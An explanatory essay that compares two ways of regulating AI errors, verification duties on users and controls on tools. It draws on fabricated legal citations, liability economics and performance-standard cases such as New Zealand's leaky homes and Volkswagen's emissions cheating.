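# Regulating AI through duties on users or controls on the tools

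## What the two approaches are and how they differ

Rules that aim to prevent harm from the errors of artificial intelligence (AI) are of two broad kinds. An *output duty* is a user's legal or professional duty to verify what an AI tool produces and to answer for its accuracy. A *tool control* regulates the AI system itself through a ban, a licence, a required design, a mandatory test or a certificate. Courts, legislatures and professional bodies have proposed or adopted both kinds, and people who work on the question disagree about which one regulation should mainly rely on.

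Much of the argument concerns *hallucinations*, false statements or invented sources that an AI model presents as real. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) attributes hallucinations to this design, because the models give statistically likely answers, which can be confident and plausible but false.

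Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a brief, the written argument that a party submits to a court. The draft cites 30 earlier decisions, some of which do not exist. The lawyer signs the brief and files it. The ABA Journal reported that in a real California insurance dispute, about nine of the 27 citations in a ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that a database of AI hallucinations in legal filings lists over 2,293 incidents.

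An output duty might require whoever signs a legal brief to make sure that every decision it cites exists, or face a fine. A tool control might forbid companies to offer a chatbot for legal research until it has passed a test of citation accuracy, or keep general-purpose chatbots out of legal work altogether. The output duty lets the lawyer use any tool she likes but holds her responsible for every invented case in her brief. The tool control gives her fewer tools to choose from, and although the companies offering them have already spent money on accuracy, the tools may still produce false citations.

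New York's courts use both approaches. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) permits lawyers and parties to use AI tools and offers judges a model rule under which signing a paper certifies that it contains no fabricated cases. The policy announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) limits the courts' own judges and staff to generative AI products on an approved list. A court system can't control what OpenAI or Microsoft build, so it controls the tools by restricting which ones its employees may use.

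### The chain from supplier to the person harmed

The *supplier* builds the tool or puts it on the market. The *user* is the person or organisation that uses the tool and acts on its output. European Union law calls the supplier a "provider" and a professional user a "deployer", while economists tend to write "developer" and "operator". The last party in the chain is whoever suffers when the output is wrong.

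De Chiara and colleagues build their economic model on this chain. An AI firm decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the user cannot see the amount. The user, an expert such as a doctor, architect or lawyer, decides whether to use the tool and then whether to pay for a check, which may miss the error. A third party bears the harm. They define a hallucination slightly more broadly than usual, as any output that rests on inexact information, including a diagnosis that happens to be right.

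The client is the most obvious victim of the brief with 30 citations, but not the only one. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling by Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court, who said such filings waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money and can damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote.

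The middle of the chain can also include more than one party. According to the court's order in the insurance case (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to make an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The second firm's lawyers did not know that AI had produced the outline and did not ask. A duty that binds only "whoever uses an AI tool" would arguably not cover them, but a duty on whoever signs the brief would not depend on what the signer knew about the outline.

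Preventing the harm requires checking the draft. *Verification cost* is the time and money a user needs to check an output well enough to rely on it. Suppose it takes five minutes to confirm in a legal database that a decision exists, and half an hour to read it closely enough to see whether it supports the point. Checking the 30 citations then takes two and a half hours for existence and fifteen hours for support. The difference matters because, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) argues, a tool that confirms only existence will pass a real decision that does not support the claim. Some errors take so much work to find that the tool saves the lawyer nothing. If the draft leaves out a decision that settles the case, Williams observes, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and she can find it only by redoing the research.

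Even when checking takes little effort, users may also accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, a tendency called *automation bias*. An output duty has to counteract this tendency, because users who have seen a tool be right 29 times come to expect it to be right the thirtieth time.

The one good reason to skip checking a tool's output is *tool qualification*, which means formal evidence that the tool is reliable enough to use without separate verification. The nearest equivalent in American legal ethics is an American Bar Association opinion, which Williams quotes, allowing a lawyer to verify less when prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams argues that this evidence does not exist for legal AI because nobody has measured, for each task, how often these tools fail, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice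 them.

### Whom a rule binds and what it specifies

Choosing between output duties and tool controls means deciding who bears the obligation. How to specify that obligation is a separate question, and people often confuse the two questions.

A *performance standard* sets the result to be reached and leaves the method open, while a *prescriptive rule* specifies the method, design or action required. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) treats the two as ends of a spectrum of how much discretion the regulator leaves. A *management-based rule* requires an organisation to analyse its own risks, plan for them and keep records. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains that the regulator penalises a firm that has no plan or does not follow the one it has. Any of these rules can bind a user or a supplier.

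| | Performance standard | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binds the user** | Every citation in a filed brief must exist | A human must read the draft before filing | A law firm must work out where AI errors could enter its filings, plan its checks and keep records |
| **Binds the supplier** | The tool may invent no more than a set share of citations in a standard test | No one may offer one kind of model, such as a general-purpose chatbot, for legal research | The supplier must identify the tool's risks, plan for them and keep records while the tool is on sale |

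A lawyer can obey the rule in one column while breaking the rule in the other. Suppose she reads every word of her draft but looks nothing up, and files it with four invented cases. She has obeyed the rule that a human must read the draft but broken the rule that every citation must exist. A colleague who files without reading a line, but whose 30 citations all happen to be real, has done the reverse. Rules often combine the two approaches. New York's model rule requires a careful review and also makes the signer certify that nothing in the paper is fictitious, so both lawyers would violate it. A bill before the New York legislature leans towards the prescriptive approach. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, it would require anyone who drafts a paper with generative AI to attach an affidavit that a human being has reviewed the source material and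 verified the content.

The table also shows that someone who wants rules to leave room for better methods has a reason to prefer the first column, but so far no reason to prefer either row. A rule that a human must read the draft binds the user and is about as rigid as a ban, while a maximum error rate binds the supplier and leaves every engineering decision open.

Performance standards can also be loose or tight. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a loose standard, that plants growing beside a railway must not become a fire hazard or block the view, with a tight one, that they must stay at least three feet from the track. For court filings, "do not mislead the court" is a loose standard and "every citation must exist" is a tight one. The tight standard is easier to apply, but it covers only part of what the court cares about, because a brief can meet it while citing a real decision that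 held the opposite of what the brief claims.

Licences and certificates can involve more than one type of regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* counts licensing as prescriptive regulation, since nobody may sell without permission. But getting permission could depend on a test score, a required design or a risk plan. The EU's AI Act combines several types of requirement. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, describes how the Act bans some practices outright and, for systems it classes as high-risk, requires both a continuing risk management process and a conformity assessment before they go to market.

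### Who argues for what

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, is an early advocate of regulating uses rather than models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the point that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers and has no effect until somebody connects it to something. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose device will never be used for harm, so a regulator who insists on a safe model can get one only by restricting the public to a narrow service. In his view, that gives a great deal of power to the few companies with access to the full version. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) makes the same argument against a California bill on large models, comparing their makers to the makers of calculators and word processors.

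Others have taken the same position. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes an attack with a hammer without dictating how to make hammers. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies that rules on AI development would burden. That is a reason to read the piece as advocacy, but not to think it wrong. In February 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

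The comparison with hammers and calculators fits some harms better than others. It is a reason not to blame a maker for what a customer sets out to do. But the lawyer with the invented cases intended nothing wrong; she asked an honest question and the tool gave her a false answer. A calculator that sometimes returned wrong sums would be defective, and few people would blame only the accountant who used it.

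Regulating use can also mean regulating the companies that run AI systems, not only the people who use them. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its code and weights (the numbers that training produces), from deployment, which means running a system built on them. He wants the law to govern deployment but not release, and he lists ChatGPT as a deployment, so his proposal would cover a company that runs a chatbot for lawyers. He also notes that people can test deployed systems carefully. His position allows much of the table's bottom row.

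Others hold that existing professional duties are enough. In *Dealing with AI Delusions*, Hay points out that solicitors in England and Wales already must not mislead the court and may put forward only properly arguable submissions. Citing a case that does not exist breaches those duties, whether or not AI produced the citation. Hay thinks lawyers would ignore a ban on AI, and that overlapping duties with different scopes and penalties make the law harder to follow. He also doubts that a duty to disclose AI use would help, because once most lawyers use these tools, nearly every brief would carry the label and it would no longer serve as a warning. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026), the New York courts' advisory committee similarly preferred the certification implicit in a signature to a ban or a disclosure requirement.

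This argument is persuasive for lawyers, who have a regulator, a licence to lose and the training to look up a case. It is much weaker for people who have none of these. Existing law can also apply to suppliers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law can deal with false statements by language models without new legislation, and draws on scholarship that likens such output to the product of a badly designed machine. That reasoning points towards holding the company behind the model liable.

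The case for supplier duties begins with users who cannot check what AI tells them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on the forum site Reddit by people who had used AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other members. A minority described checking the advice, for instance by comparing several models, but far more did not mention checking. This is weak evidence that they did not check, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of the public. Still, the finding is consistent with Williams's criticism of New York's rules, which can hold people without lawyers to the same review requirements as attorneys. In his view, this leaves the evaluation of AI to those least able to do it. He proposes shared testing and published error rates, which could support duties on either users or suppliers.

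*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that suppliers must bear some legal responsibility, even though their terms of service make users responsible for output. The AI Act goes further and makes suppliers its main target.

Some proposals don't fit neatly into either approach. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) proposes regulating the largest AI developers as companies, much as American law treats insurers, instead of regulating particular models or uses. It focuses on the distinctive risk of the most advanced systems and does not present this as the only approach. *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots*, an opinion piece from Politics at NYU, calls for rules on both the chatbot and the professional. It responds to a New York bill that would ban chatbots from giving advice while posing as licensed doctors or lawyers.

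### Three tests for a rule

*Robustness* is whether a rule still works when technology or behaviour changes. A ban on using general-purpose chatbots for legal research becomes much less effective once a company sells the same model inside a legal product. Certificates can also become outdated. A commentary in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified. A rule that every citation must exist still works when the model changes, but it is more vulnerable to changes in habits, because lawyers who see fewer errors may stop checking for them.

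*Enforceability* is whether someone can detect a breach, prove it and enforce the penalty. Opposing counsel can look up 30 citations in an afternoon, but nobody outside the office can see whether a human read the draft. An error rate is only as reliable as the test that produced it, and Williams warns that a benchmark measures performance on a real matter only if the matter resembles the cases in the benchmark.

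*Gaps* are the people and situations that a rule does not cover. A tenant who follows a chatbot's advice and moves out never signs a court paper, so a duty that applies to signing court papers cannot protect her. A licensing scheme for companies that sell AI services does not cover someone who downloads a freely available model, alters it and runs it at home. Howard notes that once a supplier has released the weights, there is no technical way to stop people from doing this.

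## Working out who can prevent an error at the least cost

Long before AI, lawyers and economists argued about whether to burden the user of a dangerous thing or its maker. They usually start from the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea central to accident law in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman calls the book the most important work in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law under which victims sue for compensation.

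In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that when nobody is certain whether an activity is worth its risks, the cost of the harm should fall on whoever is best placed to weigh its benefits against its risks. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the party who can avoid the harm most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, the cost should go to the party who can most easily get the right person to act, for instance by paying them. Efficiency is only one of their grounds for choosing a rule, and the distribution of wealth is another.

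A lawyer checking an AI-drafted brief with 30 citations must look up each decision herself, while a supplier that connects its tool to a legal database can run the same check automatically for every customer. The supplier is therefore probably the cheapest cost avoider for invented citations. The lawyer is better placed to judge whether a real decision supports the argument, because she knows the argument best. Neither has a cheap way to find a decision that the draft left out. A rule that makes one party responsible for all AI errors will therefore include some that the other could prevent at less cost.

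The advice for unclear cases also applies to some extent here. A lawyer in a small firm cannot bargain with OpenAI about how it trains its models, while a supplier reaches all its customers through its prices and terms. De Chiara and colleagues mention that Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over AI-generated material, taking on a cost that terms of service often leave with users.

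### Paying for harm or regulating in advance

Once lawmakers know who can prevent an error at the least cost, they still have to decide how to make them do it. The law can make them pay after harm occurs, which is *liability*, or tell them beforehand what to do. An output duty usually involves some liability, since the user answers for the result. Tool controls mostly work in advance. Another option is supplier liability, under which nobody tests, licenses or bans the tool, but the supplier pays when it causes harm.

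Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each system costs to run. He thinks existing law broadly follows these considerations. Liability mostly governs ordinary accidents, while regulators directly constrain many hazards to health and the environment, where harm is often hard to trace.

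Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the argument mathematically. In the model, people differ in how much harm they could do. Each person knows their own risk, but the regulator knows only how risks vary across the group, so it must set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average person, so safe people spend too much on care and dangerous people too little.

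Liability lets people match their care to their own risk, but it weakens when they cannot pay for the harm they cause or may escape a lawsuit. Suppose a firm could cause $1 million of harm, owns $400,000 and has an even chance of being sued. It will take only as much care as if the harm were $200,000. In Shavell's model, the best policy is usually to combine liability with regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous people to take more care than the standard requires. Regulation alone works as well as the combination when liability is very weak, and liability alone is best when everyone can pay in full and victims always sue.

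A test that every legal chatbot must pass has the same weakness as Shavell's uniform standard. It requires the same accuracy for a parking dispute as for a murder appeal, though the lawyer knows which one she is working on. She is less likely to know how often the tool fails, and the regulator won't know unless somebody measures it.

### When users harm somebody else

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers, which can injure people who never bought them. They found that if users can pay for all the harm they cause, only users should be liable. Users who expect to pay for harm will take care, and they will pay more for a safer product, so manufacturers have a reason to make one even though they aren't liable.

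Holding users liable fails when they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. They take too little care and prefer cheap, dangerous products, which manufacturers then supply. Hay and Spier propose making the user pay as much as she can and the manufacturer pay the rest. If all users are alike, no other way of dividing strict liability (liability without proof of fault) between the two does better.

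When users differ, making the manufacturer pay for the harm they cause can drive away the harmless ones and leave the dangerous ones. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay compensation. If the manufacturer must pay instead, the average harm of $3 pushes the price to $13 and the 99 harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyer remains. An AI supplier that cannot tell careful law firms from careless ones would face a version of this problem, although the size of the effect depends entirely on who stops buying when the price rises.

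All of this assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is when they buy it. Someone choosing a gun can see whether it has a lock, but a lawyer choosing a chatbot can't see how carefully the supplier tested it. De Chiara and colleagues built their model around that difference.

### When a check is worth its cost

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, an expert chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial asks an AI tool for a recommendation. De Chiara and colleagues chose the values below for an illustrative graph, and they are not measurements of any real tool or profession.

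| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The lawyer's gain from going to trial | 4 |
| H | Harm to the client if the trial goes badly | 20 |
| d | The lawyer's own loss if it goes badly, such as damage to her reputation | 4 |
| q | Chance that a trial would go badly | 0.3 |
| p | Accuracy: the chance that the recommendation rests on sound information | varies |
| m | Chance that a check exposes a hallucination | 0.8 |
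| k | Cost of a check | 0.2 |

Without the tool, a lawyer who must compensate her client should settle. Going to trial brings her 4 and costs her an average of 0.3 × (20 + 4) = 7.2, a net loss of 3.2.

The tool's recommendation is always right when it is based on sound information, which happens with probability p, and right half the time, by luck, when it is hallucinated. The tool therefore gives the right answer with probability (1 + p)/2. If it recommends settling, the user settles. If it recommends a trial, the user can settle anyway, go to trial at once, or pay for a check and go to trial only if the check finds nothing wrong.

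Suppose p is 0.5 and she handles 200 such cases. The tool recommends a trial in 120 of them, and 50 of those recommendations are hallucinations. Checking all 120 costs 24 and exposes 40 of the 50 hallucinations. Discarding those 40 saves her 3.2 each on average, or 128 in total, which is well above the cost of checking.

Now suppose that p is 0.95 and she handles 2,000 cases. The tool recommends a trial in 1,380 of them. As before, 50 of these recommendations are hallucinations, and checking exposes 40 of them, which saves 128. But the 1,380 checks cost 276, so she does better by trusting the tool.

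With very inaccurate tools, checking fails for a different reason. So many hallucinations slip past the check that she should settle whatever it finds. Checking therefore pays only between two levels of accuracy. If G stands for the 3.2 that she loses on average by going to trial on a worthless recommendation, so that G = q(H + d) − V, the two thresholds are:

- Lower threshold = [(1 − m)G + k] / [(1 − m)G + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)]
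- Upper threshold = [mG − k] / [mG − k + 2(1 − q)k]

With the values in the table, a liable lawyer settles when the tool's accuracy is below about 0.14, checks its recommendation when accuracy is between 0.14 and about 0.89, and relies on it without checking above that. At 0.89, the recommendation is right about 95% of the time. Without checking, she would ignore any tool with an accuracy below 0.36, so checking makes tools between 0.14 and 0.36 usable.

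The range of accuracy in which checking is worthwhile depends heavily on k, the cost of a check. Raising k from 0.2 to 1 shrinks the range to between 0.28 and 0.53, and once k exceeds about 1.42, checking is never worthwhile. Reading a decision to see whether it supports a claim costs six times as much as looking up whether it exists, a slightly larger increase than the fivefold one here. If a check costs only 0.02, it is worthwhile until accuracy reaches about 0.99. The model therefore supports a duty to look up every citation much more strongly than a duty to redo the tool's legal reasoning.

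The range also depends on how well the lawyer checks. If the lawyer catches only 40% of hallucinations, perhaps because of automation bias, the range narrows to between 0.28 and 0.79. The model takes m as given, and experiments would have to measure how many errors people actually catch.

When the lawyer is liable for all the harm, her choice is also the best one for society because she bears every cost of her decision. This holds even above 0.89, where she stops checking and some clients suffer harm that a check would have prevented. Requiring her to check every output there would cost more than the harm it prevented.

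### Why supplier liability gets better as tools improve

Suppose the supplier must compensate the client whenever the lawyer follows a recommendation to go to trial and the trial goes badly. The lawyer now risks only her own loss of 4, or 1.2 on average, and she gains 4 from the trial. She would go ahead even if she knew the recommendation was a hallucination, so she never checks it, however little a check costs.

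Professionals with more to lose behave differently. If d is 20 instead of 4, the lawyer checks between about 0.10 and 0.83 even though the supplier pays the client. A fine or suspension that she cannot pass on to the supplier would have much the same effect, if it reliably followed the harm. This is one reason to think professional discipline can still be useful alongside supplier liability. De Chiara and colleagues also find that strong concern for reputation can make experts check too much, or avoid a useful tool because they know they will not bother to check it.

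Supplier liability gives the supplier a reason to improve the tool, since each improvement reduces the compensation it expects to pay. When only the user is liable, the supplier does not invest in accuracy that buyers cannot see, because it cannot charge more for the improvement and does not pay for the harm.

Under user liability, users do the right amount of checking, but the supplier makes no hidden investment in accuracy. Under supplier liability, the supplier does invest, though less than would be ideal, because it ignores some of the benefit to the user. Supplier liability also distorts checking, and in this case the lawyer does none.

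Which is better depends on how good the tool would be without the supplier's investment. De Chiara and colleagues call this the baseline accuracy, the level that publicly available technology has already reached. In their graph, raising accuracy by Δp from a baseline of p₀ costs the supplier 5[Δp(1 + p₀)]². Their formulas then give the following net values for each use of the tool, after subtracting harm, checking and investment:

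| Baseline accuracy | User liable, accuracy hidden | Supplier liable, accuracy hidden | User liable, accuracy public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 0.65 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.76 |
| 0.80 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.22 |

When accuracy is hidden, supplier liability becomes better than user liability at a baseline of about 0.65. The lawyer would still check at that point if she were liable, but she would have fewer hallucinations to catch, and the supplier's investment is worth more than her checks. The exact crossing point means little because it comes from invented values. The direction is more robust, since under the model's assumptions supplier liability is always better once the baseline is high enough. A legislature could therefore choose the right rule today and have it become the wrong one within a few years, even if neither the law nor users' behavior changes.

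For less dangerous activities, which with these values means those with a chance of harm below about one in six, supplier liability is better from the start. A user would take the risky action even without a tool, and who is liable makes no difference to whether she checks, so liability affects only who has a reason to invest.

De Chiara and colleagues note that splitting liability between user and supplier brings some of the benefits of each rule, and that the best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more. In this example, an even split works badly. Checking is worthwhile for the lawyer only if she expects to pay at least 51% of the harm, so she stops checking altogether, and the supplier has only half the incentive to invest. At a baseline of 0.50, the net value is 0.84, lower than if either were liable for all of the harm.

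### Making accuracy public

When buyers can see the tool's true accuracy, as in the last column of the table, user liability is best at every baseline. A liable lawyer will pay more for a tool that exposes her to fewer claims, so the supplier can recover the cost of improving it. She also still has the right incentive to check. This is the same result Hay and Spier found, as De Chiara and colleagues point out.

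The argument for supplier liability depends heavily on buyers' ignorance of how accurate the tools are. Reliable public error rates, of the kind Williams wants for legal AI, would strengthen the case for an output duty, but only if they measured the particular tool's accuracy on the buyer's intended task. If buyers have only a general sense that chatbots have improved, they know about the baseline, but that knowledge gives no individual supplier a reason to exceed it.

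Real suppliers spend money on accuracy even where users carry most of the legal risk. This suggests that the model's prediction of no investment is too strong, though it doesn't refute the model, because customers notice some errors. The prediction should be most accurate for errors that users rarely discover, such as the decision missing from the brief.

### Making the supplier liable only if the user checked

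Another way to get both checking and investment is to hold the user liable unless she checked, and the supplier liable if she did. A lawyer who looked up her citations would not be liable, and the supplier would pay for any errors she missed.

De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule produces too much checking, because a check now gives the lawyer protection from liability as well as information. With the values above, she keeps checking until the tool's accuracy reaches about 0.93, instead of 0.89. Above that, she prefers to take the risk herself, so the supplier escapes liability and has no reason to improve the tool. Ordinary supplier liability is therefore better for very accurate tools.

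The rule also depends on what she can prove. If she can prove that she ran a check but not what it found, she will check until accuracy reaches about 0.95 and then go to trial whatever the result. The check then only shifts liability to the supplier. If she must also prove that the check found nothing wrong, she has a reason to act on the result. For a citation, a saved search record showing that the decision exists might be enough. It is harder to imagine a record that would prove a lawyer had considered the tool's advice on settlement and honestly found no fault with it.

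Where courts can verify both the check and its result, this conditional rule does at least as well as user liability whenever a liable user would check. Pure user liability can therefore be the best choice only if the result of a check cannot be proved and the user has little reputation at stake. De Chiara and colleagues warn that proof may often be unavailable and litigation too expensive, so they do not treat this finding as ruling out user liability.

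### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that whoever is liable pays for all the harm, but many users could not afford to. Suppose the lawyer can pay only 10 of the 20 her client loses. That is 50% of the loss, and checking is worthwhile for her only if she expects to pay at least 51%, so she never checks. An even chance of escaping a claim would have the same effect. If the law holds only her liable, no one checks the tool's output or invests in the tool, and at a baseline of 0.50 its net value falls from 1.12 to 0.60.

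Hay and Spier's remedy, with the supplier covering the shortfall, raises that to 0.84, while making the supplier pay for everything raises it to 0.99. Their rule is no longer the best in this example, because the lawyer's partial liability discourages the supplier from investing but doesn't make her check. The example is extreme in that she either checks or doesn't, while users in Hay and Spier's model can take a little more care when they have a little more to lose. Still, it gives reason to doubt that users with few assets should always pay first.

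Hay and Spier consider compulsory insurance, which would ensure that victims receive compensation. They point out that premiums will reflect the average user if insurers cannot tell safe users from dangerous ones, and that insurance alone does not give manufacturers a reason to build safer products.

The model also assumes that users have correct beliefs about accuracy. They cannot see the supplier's investment, but they know the baseline and correctly predict what the supplier will do. A user who believes that a tool's accuracy is 0.95 when it is 0.6 will not check it, however heavy her liability, because she thinks checking would waste money. Her mistake reduces the net value of each use from 1.43 to 1.04. Shavell's model suggests that in cases like this, if a regulator knows something about the risk that the parties underestimate, a required standard can correct the carelessness that liability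 alone would leave.

Finally, the model has only one supplier and one user. De Chiara and colleagues leave open whether competition would encourage investment in accuracy. Having a single user also obscures the fact that a software supplier can pay for an improvement once and deliver it to every customer, while each customer must pay for her own checks. With many users, the case for putting some of the burden on the supplier is probably stronger than the table implies.

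The model also does not cover chains of suppliers. A legal research product, for example, may combine one company's language model with another company's database. Hay and Spier raise the same problem with the Oklahoma City bombing, for which Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck from different companies. They ask whether all of those companies should be responsible, and leave the question to later research.

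### What this leaves open about certification

De Chiara and colleagues compare ways of allocating liability. Their model has no regulator, test or licence, so it cannot show whether certification would be better than user or supplier liability. They mention regulation in advance only to say that it may be needed when the liable party cannot pay.

A certificate that requires a minimum accuracy could force the supplier to make improvements that nobody would otherwise reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the test costs and how well it predicts performance in use, and the model includes neither. A certificate that instead publishes the measured accuracy would inform buyers and so make user liability work better.

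A certificate might also let users stop checking, which is the purpose of tool qualification. A single pass mark then has the same problem as Shavell's uniform standard. The lawyer in the example should stop checking when accuracy reaches 0.89. If a bad trial would cost her client 200 instead of 20, she should keep checking until accuracy reaches about 0.994. A tool certified at 0.95 would be accurate enough to use unchecked in the first case but not in the second, and she could not tell this from a certificate that showed only a pass.

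## Learning from outcome rules and prescriptive rules in building, vehicles and pollution

A minimum accuracy for an AI tool would be a performance standard, a type of rule governments have used for decades for buildings, cars and power stations. Since 1993, US presidents have directed federal agencies to prefer such standards to prescriptive rules where feasible. The usual argument is that a firm free to choose how it meets a target will look for the cheapest method and switch to better ones as they appear.

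Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that this case is still mostly theoretical. Coglianese and colleagues searched the academic literature and asked officials and researchers at a workshop and members of an international mailing list, but found no systematic studies comparing performance standards with other rules. Lori Bennear and Coglianese describe much the same gap in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual cases, which can show how a rule failed but rarely whether a different rule would have done better.

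### When a performance standard can work

An outcome rule works only if someone can define the result and keep measuring it. That is fairly easy for a factory chimney with a monitor inside, but much harder for a rare disaster such as a fire in a tall building, where the regulator has to rely on a model's prediction. Coglianese and colleagues report a worry that firms may interpret their own models too favourably, which one workshop participant called "legitimate self-delusion".

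The measurement must also match the goal. Coglianese gives two examples where it did not in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review). US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults struggled with the containers too, and some left them open, which put children at risk again. Regulators eventually added a test of whether adults could open them. The early air bag test used dummies the size of an average man, and bags that passed it endangered children and smaller adults.

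A test of citation accuracy could go wrong in the same way. A research tool that cited only a few famous decisions would score well because it produced few fake citations, but it would leave out more of the cases a lawyer needs.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code under the Building Act 1991, which came into force in January 1993. Builders could still use the old approved methods, or they could propose an "alternative solution" and use tests, expert advice or a comparison with approved methods to show that it met the code. The government hoped for cheaper and more inventive building.

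According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, a Mediterranean style became popular from the mid-1990s, with balconies, no eaves, and smooth outer walls of stucco, fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene. Builders often fixed this cladding to the timber frame without leaving a gap for drainage, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, the water could not get out, and the frames rotted. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 42,000 dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 had failed (range 22,000 to 89,000), and put the cost of dealing with them at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices.

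A combination of decisions caused this. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) point out in *Weathertight buildings* that the industry adopted the new cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed a protection that had kept conventional houses dry. Even people who warned about a particular change did not foresee the combined effect.

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004), the political scientist Peter May blames the way buildings were checked more than the performance standard itself. An owner could seek approval from the local council or a private certifier, and the council had to accept a private certifier's certificate. Many certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the councils could judge how an unfamiliar cladding system would perform. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction. Developers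 could choose where to build and who would approve the work, so the standard of approval fell.

The code also had gaps, though accounts differ on their size. Bennear and Coglianese write that it covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. The official investigation that May cites was less critical, finding that the requirements on external moisture had too little detail and that the code had no objective concerning shelter.

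May thinks the old prescriptive rules would not have prevented the leaks, because similar cladding failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. But he thinks that under the old rules New Zealand would probably have caught the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code.

Layton even doubts that the change of code was a net loss. The NZ$11.3 billion cost is equal to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and some of it came many years later. Zuccollo and Hensen report that his adjustments bring the net cost to about NZ$1.4 billion, which a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset. The 1.8% is the gain needed to break even, not a measured gain, but the calculation is still a good reason not to judge a rule only by its most expensive failure.

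The homeowners' attempts to recover their losses illustrate Shavell's point about people who cannot pay. The law let an owner recover the whole loss from any party at fault. By the time the rot appeared, many of the building companies no longer existed, so councils paid most of the compensation, and central government later took over part of the bill. Layton also cites a 2009 government review that found many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. The two law firms in the California insurance case made a similar mistake when each left the research unchecked.

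Both official investigations nevertheless endorsed the performance-based approach. In 2004 New Zealand replaced the regime with one that Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes as still performance-based but more conservative. The leaks are strong evidence against letting builders choose their methods when nobody competent checks the result, but weaker evidence against performance standards in general.

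### Volkswagen and the test it could recognise

American regulators measured exhaust emissions against a numerical limit, but Volkswagen still evaded it for seven years. The rule capped the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and left the engineering to the manufacturer. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche equipped certain diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

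The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* states that the first official notice, in September 2015, concerned four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) puts the number at about 482,000.

The official test did not expose the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, with raising questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in actual use. When the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

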